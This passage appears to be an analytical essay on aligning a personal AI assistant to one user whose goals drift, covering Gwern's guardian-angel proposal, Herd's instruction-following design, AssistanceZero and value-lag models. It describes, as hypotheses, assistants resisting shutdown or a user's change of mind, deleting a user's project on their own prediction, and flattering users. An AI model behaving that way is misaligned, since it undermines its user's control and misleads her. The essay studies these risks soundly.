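The benchmark can also be accused of paternalism. In another of its tests, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and explains why they want it to decide, for instance because they are under stress. The model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. This protects the user's agency if the researchers are right about what agency requires, but it also refuses the user's request. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what supports agency.

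### When approval is good evidence

If Ines says she is glad to have changed, her approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because she now judges by her new goals. Suppose that 95% of people whose goals changed for the better are glad afterwards, and so are 85% of people whose goals changed for the worse. An observer who starts out undecided about Ines should then raise the probability that her change was good from 50% to only about 53%. With the same invented figures, regret would be more informative, raising the probability that the change was bad from 50% to 75%.

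A person's approval of a change in their goals is better evidence that the change is acceptable if they would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Informed reflection is one way to achieve this. The observer could show Ines some of her old essays and what she used to say about her writing, and explain how the assistant's drafts had influenced her. She should then have time to think without using the same assistant.

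She also needs real alternatives, such as an assistant that drafts in her old style just as quickly, or enough free time to write for herself.

The best evidence would come from letting Ines go back to writing without the assistant. She could do this for a few months, with help to recover any skill she had lost, and then decide. The villagers' approval in Nussbaum's example is persuasive partly because they had lived both ways. Omar could try going back more easily, by not programming for a while and seeing whether he misses it.

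Even this might not settle the matter, because months of writing alone could change Ines again. If she prefers the drafts both while using the assistant and after a long break from it, that is a good reason to accept her new goal. If she prefers whichever way of writing she has been practising, neither preference is more clearly her real one. The observer would then have to use something other than her approval to judge the change, such as whether she can still write both ways. Whether an assistant should ever act on such doubts against her present wishes is a separate question.

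## Proposals for a model aligned to one person

A model that served only Ines would need rules for what to do when her goals change and for whether it may ever act against her present wishes. These rules would depend largely on how the developer gives the model her goals. One design copies her values into the model as its own goals. The other gives the model the single goal of doing what she wants, whatever that turns out to be.

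### Copying the person

The independent writer Gwern, in *Guardian Angels* (2026), makes the most ambitious case for copying a person. Everyone would have a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences. The model would do most of the person's work and screen their messages for fraud, while the person decided what was worth doing, much as a board directs a company.

Gwern objects that training today's chatbots on the pooled preferences of many raters gives them all one bland personality, and that what a user teaches them mostly disappears after the session or is reduced to a short note such as "lives in San Francisco". Gwern would instead start from a model that can write in as many styles as possible, then keep updating its weights to fit one person.

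For Ines, the developer would first train the model to predict the next word in everything she has written, including her emails, chats and old drafts. To predict her writing well, the model has to learn a good deal about what she values. Whenever she writes something new, the software trains the model on that too, a technique called dynamic evaluation. This takes at least three times as much computation as only running the model, because each update also has to work backwards through the network to correct the weights.

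Gwern would keep such narrow training from damaging the model's other abilities by mixing in some older or general text. This method, called replay, might add as little as 5% to the cost, and Gwern considers the problem largely solved for big models. A harder problem is that a model often can't use a fact from its training unless a question resembles the original wording. The software would therefore summarize, paraphrase and comment on Ines's records, and train the model on the results as well. If the software misread her midnight acceptance as a preference, the model would learn that mistake in several wordings.

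Everyday records are also repetitive, so the model would ask questions. Gwern suggests training several slightly different copies and using their uncertainty to choose what to ask. Suppose three copies put the chance that Ines would open an essay with a failure at 10%, 50% and 90%. Her answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong, so the question is worth her time. The software then trains the model on her answer so that it can avoid repeating the mistake. From time to time, the software also replaces the copy that predicts her worst. Gwern expects the questions to drop to a few hard ones a day.

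### What Gwern claims and what Gwern has shown

A principal–agent problem arises when someone who acts for another person has interests or information of their own. Gwern claims that a guardian angel "weakly solves" this problem by making the model and the person as alike as possible. The solution is weak because it doesn't extend to controlling AI far more capable than people. Gwern argues that a model serving one person only needs its values to drift slowly enough not to matter within that person's lifetime, and that it can always ask the person when it is unsure.

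Gwern sets three principles for such a system. It should enhance the person instead of replacing them. It should respect their mental sovereignty, so that nobody, including the developer, uses it to steer them in a direction that isn't their own. And it should help them develop their own ideals and personality. The last two can conflict. Ines doesn't yet have the ideals she might develop, so a model that helps her find them will sometimes have to suggest something that didn't come from her.

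Earlier research covers the separate techniques, such as replay and dynamic evaluation, but Gwern reports no results for the whole system. The prototype, planned for summer 2026, would fine-tune a model of under 100 billion weights on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text, including more than a million chat messages. One test would be whether the model can turn a one-sentence description of a topic into an essay Gwern would publish unchanged. Even if it could, the approach might not work for most people, who have published far less than Gwern. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a follow-up by another writer, proposes testing such models on recordings of a person's screen instead, but the benchmark is still only a plan.

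Gwern argues that only the person can judge whether the model understands them, and would track how often the person endorses its drafts and how much they edit them. Both measures would improve just as much if the person came to want what the model writes. Gwern also plans to measure how well the prototype predicts comments it has not trained on, which is a better test as long as the person wrote them before using the model. A developer who kept the first version of the model and a set of the person's early choices could work out whether the model had adapted to the person or the person to the model.

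### Pointing to the person

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd describes a system whose only motive is to keep taking and following its principal's commands. It works out what the commands mean and checks before acting. Herd doesn't want it to try to be helpful, because that would leave too much to its own idea of help. He is writing about artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of the mental work people do, but a personal assistant could have the same goal.

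Herd lists the weaknesses himself in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). If the system's goal is to finish Ines's last instruction, her changing her mind is an obstacle, and a capable system might try to prevent it. If its goal is to follow her next instruction, it has a reason to avoid being switched off before she gives one. Herd suggests putting shutdown on request first, openness to new instructions second and the current task third, though he finds this ranking uncomfortably clumsy. The system also has to identify its principal and handle cases where she dies or somebody impersonates her.

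Memory makes pointing to a person's goals less distinct from copying them. Herd warns that a system which reasons about what its goals mean, and remembers its conclusions, has in effect changed its goals. If Ines's assistant decides in March that by "a good essay" she means one that starts with the problem, and stores that conclusion, it may still be following it in December.

An assistance game, like the cooperative game in which only the human knows the reward, also aligns the assistant to one person but relies less on commands. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a large one in a version of Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. The player has a house in mind, out of more than 10^400 possible structures, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

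The assistant predicts what the player will do and which blocks are right, then plans its own moves around those predictions. Working alone, a simulated player completed about 71% of a house with 200 block changes. Together, the player and the assistant completed about 80%, and the player made only 158 changes. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built some walls too high, it removed the extra blocks after the player knocked out one of them.

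This is good evidence that a model can serve a goal it has to infer, and it shows an advantage over copying the player. A copy would tend to do whatever the player was about to do, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues wanted an assistant that complements the player, for instance by finishing the roof while the player builds another part of the house. But the plan for the house is fixed, so if a player came to prefer the assistant's roof, the game would still score both of them by the original plan.

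According to a reply to Herd on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, the two designs end up functioning the same way. To do what Ines means, a system has to understand her values, and if it understood them perfectly and acted on them, it would function as though it had them. That may be true at any one moment, but when she changes her mind, only the model that aims at whatever she wants follows her new wish straight away. The model with a copy of her values has a reason to disagree with her until the software retrains it.

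Neither design protects people other than its user. A reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, asked whether someone could use a guardian angel to replicate a successful scammer. Another reader answered "Definitely!" and considered this central to the proposal. Herd raises the same concern about systems that follow instructions, because the instructions may be foolish or malicious.

### Objections to the copy

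The sharpest criticisms of Gwern's proposal come from informal comments, mostly in the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels*. One commenter asks what the model should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. It could find her better odds or help her stop, and she wants both. Training the model to predict her words may make this worse, because it learns more from the subjects she writes about often. If she messages friends about odds every evening and writes once a month that she will quit, far more of the training data will be about betting than about quitting.

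Gwern would have the model ask her. Her answer might differ between a quiet Sunday and a match, so it would be better to ask her when she is calm, let her set a rule for future requests to bet, and make her wait a few days before changing it. This works for conflicts she can foresee. It is less useful in the commenter's other example, of a person whose marriage is ending and who sometimes wants help to stay and sometimes wants help to leave.

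A commenter who tried fine-tuning models to match their own behaviour found the results "extremely biased". They see no way to distinguish a model that matches a person's wishes from one that flatters that person. I think this view is too pessimistic.

A faithful copy of a person and a model that flatters her will differ whenever she is hard on her own work. If Ines threw away eight of her last ten openings, a faithful copy should reject most of those eight, while a flattering model would praise them all. The test needs judgements she made before the model could influence them. Training on her records should also produce less flattery than training on ratings, which made the models in PRISM-X more sycophantic. But in Gwern's plan the model also learns from the drafts she accepts, and accepting a draft is a form of rating.

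The same commenter imagines a model that deletes a project because it correctly predicts that its user, Ines, will never finish it. She may still want to keep the project. Predicting what she will do doesn't give the model permission to do it for her, so the model would have to ask her before doing anything she couldn't undo.

Gwern calls the copy trustworthy "by definition" because it shares the person's values. Another LessWrong commenter replies that a twin may treat the person as a rival, since goals that refer to oneself would refer to the twin once copied. A model that copied Ines's wish for admiration, for example, would want admiration for itself. Training the model to understand that it works for her might well produce an ally, but its loyalty would come from the added goal of serving her rather than from its resemblance to her. That goal would then be the safest part of the design.

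This commenter also objects to Gwern's promise that the model will emulate a person's outputs "but with higher quality". Learning to predict Ines's essays teaches a model to write essays as good as hers. To write better ones, it needs a standard for what counts as better, and making a system more capable without distorting its values is most of the alignment problem. Gwern's partial answer is that much of the improvement can come from effort. The model can brainstorm more openings than Ines has time for, criticise each line and revise repeatedly, and she can judge the result by her own standards. That seems reasonable for essays, where she can recognise a better version, but it gives her little protection in work she can't judge.

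Her judgement also limits how much the model can do. Gwern aims for a hundredfold increase in output, from less than one good piece a month to as many as three a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 160 minutes to read, criticise and check each one. Someone who did this every day would read a great deal of the model's prose, which might change her own opinions. In experiments, biased writing suggestions have shifted people's opinions after one short essay.

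Several commenters fear that relying on such a model would weaken the person. One compares the proposal to a "whispering earring", from a short story in which an earring gives its wearers excellent advice until they can no longer think for themselves. Gwern would have the model bring the person only hard questions, so that they keep practising on the decisions that matter. Another commenter has a coding agent that sometimes stops to check whether its user understands the terms in a request. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes a similar tool, a patient coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help.

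These are sensible designs, but nobody has shown that they preserve people's abilities over years of use. They are also hard to reconcile with Gwern's hope that questions will become rare. A model that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to detect that Ines has changed, and by the time questions are rare, it will have written much of the new text in her records.

### Which Ines the model should serve

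Even without AI, a person's preferences can change from one day to the next. Kanwal and Tran point out that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so a plan can look different when the day comes. Acting on a preference can also change it, most often when it was weak or uncertain. Ines's midnight choice between an unfamiliar kind of essay and an evening's work fits that description.

According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), when a person's moral judgements shift over time, which period's judgements an AI should follow depends on why they changed. Later answers deserve more weight if they reflect a more settled view, and less if the person has stopped considering all the information. If the person is still making up their mind, the system should keep asking. Ines's case is difficult because she has changed for good and bad reasons at once.

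Suppose that on 10 January 2025 she writes that she wants to open with the failed experiment so that panels remember her question. Over the next two years she accepts dozens of problem-first drafts. In June 2026 she spends a week at a clinic and starts to hope that one day she will write clearly enough for patients to follow her work. On 1 December 2026 she asks for an essay for a new funder. By now she finds the story of the failed experiment self-indulgent, and a careful study would show that the drafts caused most of that change.

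The invented scores below show how much each essay is worth to Ines as she was, as she is and as she hopes to be.

| Essay | January 2025 | December 2026 | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the failed experiment | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Opens with the problem | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Written so that patients can follow it | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A model that serves Ines as she was in January 2025 writes about the failed experiment. This reverses the effect of the drafts, but it also ignores what she learned at the clinic. The model follows a note she wrote almost two years ago over what she wants now, when she is asking for help.

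If the model serves a person's present self, it gives her what she asks for but treats a taste that it largely created as her own.

If the model serves the person she hopes to become, it writes the essay for patients. The panel may want more technical detail than that essay has room for, and she could lose the grant. She also hoped to learn to write this way, which requires her to do some of the work herself. Her hopes are the least documented of the three, so the model has the most freedom to guess at them.

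In Gwern's proposal, training on years of records favours Ines's past goals, asking her questions favours her present ones, and the principle of self-actualisation favours her future ones. Herd's design is simpler because it follows her present instructions.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person should choose what scores best on a weighted total of the values of their past, present and future selves, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explain in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. With equal weights, the essay for patients scores highest, with an average of 6.7, ahead of 6.3 for the failed experiment and 5 for the problem-first essay. If her past self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the failed experiment comes first. If her present self gets 80% and the others 10% each, the problem-first essay does. The choice therefore depends on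 the weights, and an assistant that has changed her present scores has also changed the total.

Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned about serving the past. In their mathematical model, people's values adapt to changing circumstances while an assistant pulls them back towards its record of what they used to value. When circumstances change at a steady rate, one person with one assistant ends up behind by this many steps of time:

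lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the person adapts. With the simulations' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, she would be 20 steps behind. If the assistant updated its record five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24 steps, which favours Gwern's constant retraining.

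She might not notice the delay, because the assistant's record is only 1/λ, or 10, steps behind her own values, however strongly the assistant pulls on them. In the model, people keep using an assistant that seems to agree with them, so they go on trusting one that is delaying them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and add that a flattering assistant would make it harder to escape by hiding the remaining disagreement.

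These simulations involved no people, and the model assumes that circumstances determine which values suit a person best. But Ines's wish to be remembered for an odd question may be worth keeping even if every funder rewards something else. The assistant in the model also pulls people only towards their own past, whereas the one Ines used pulled her towards the kind of essay it writes for everybody. Faster updating would only have helped her assistant record the effect it had on her.

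### Acting against present wishes

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If it refuses, it is at least acting on authority she gave it. Ines never gave her assistant that authority, and a model that overruled her based on a theory about her real self would be hard to distinguish from one with goals of its own.

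It therefore makes sense for the assistant to follow Ines's current preferences by default but give her a way to question them. On 1 December it could show her the note from January 2025, tell her that its own drafts probably changed her mind, and offer a version that opens with the failed experiment. If she still wanted the problem first, it would write that, but she would at least know about its probable influence.

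People like Alice could authorise an assistant to do more. Even then, a delay seems safer than a permanent refusal, because Alice may recover or may have been wrong about her diet. An assistant that waited until the next morning would protect her from a passing craving without binding her for life to one decision.

Smaller choices need only an occasional reminder. In an example from *SPEAR*, a traveller says that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves $100, and the agent may turn that into a rule for every later trip. The remedy is for the agent to ask whether to keep the rule. Asking about everything would soon become tiresome, so an assistant would have to limit its questions to defaults that matter or that it introduced itself.

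Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person who changes has one correct objective, but they are cautiously optimistic. People have no complete theory of how to help someone whose wishes change, yet they manage to help their friends in ways both sides find acceptable.

### What Guardian Angel Intelligence says it is building

Gwern has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the proposal. Its stated purpose is to use AI to advance "human amplification, sovereignty, and self-actualization". It plans to sell first to people such as researchers and chief executives, for whom $1,000 a month would be a small expense, and to offer cheaper versions to everyone else later. Gwern favours a public benefit corporation in which the founders keep most of the votes, and would release most or all of the software and research.

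A guardian angel would hold its user's most sensitive records, so Gwern expects it to run on tamper-proof servers over encrypted connections. The user could check what software a server was running before trusting it. Such checks can protect the user from a company that secretly changes the model, but they can't detect the model's influence on the user.

Gwern knows of no company that offers an acceptable guardian angel. He thinks most rivals automate routine work or imitate a business's data, and that even fine-tuning specialists such as Thinking Machines and Workshop Labs seem to concentrate on simple business uses. Gwern is a competitor, and these companies might describe their aims differently.

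The business plan avoids the bad incentive to keep Ines chatting, which a company that earned money from attention would have. Gwern treats the time people spend with the product as something to reduce, so the company would want her to finish and leave. But subscriptions still reward dependence. If she could no longer write an application without the model, she would have a strong reason to keep paying for it, even if it asked her only one question a day.
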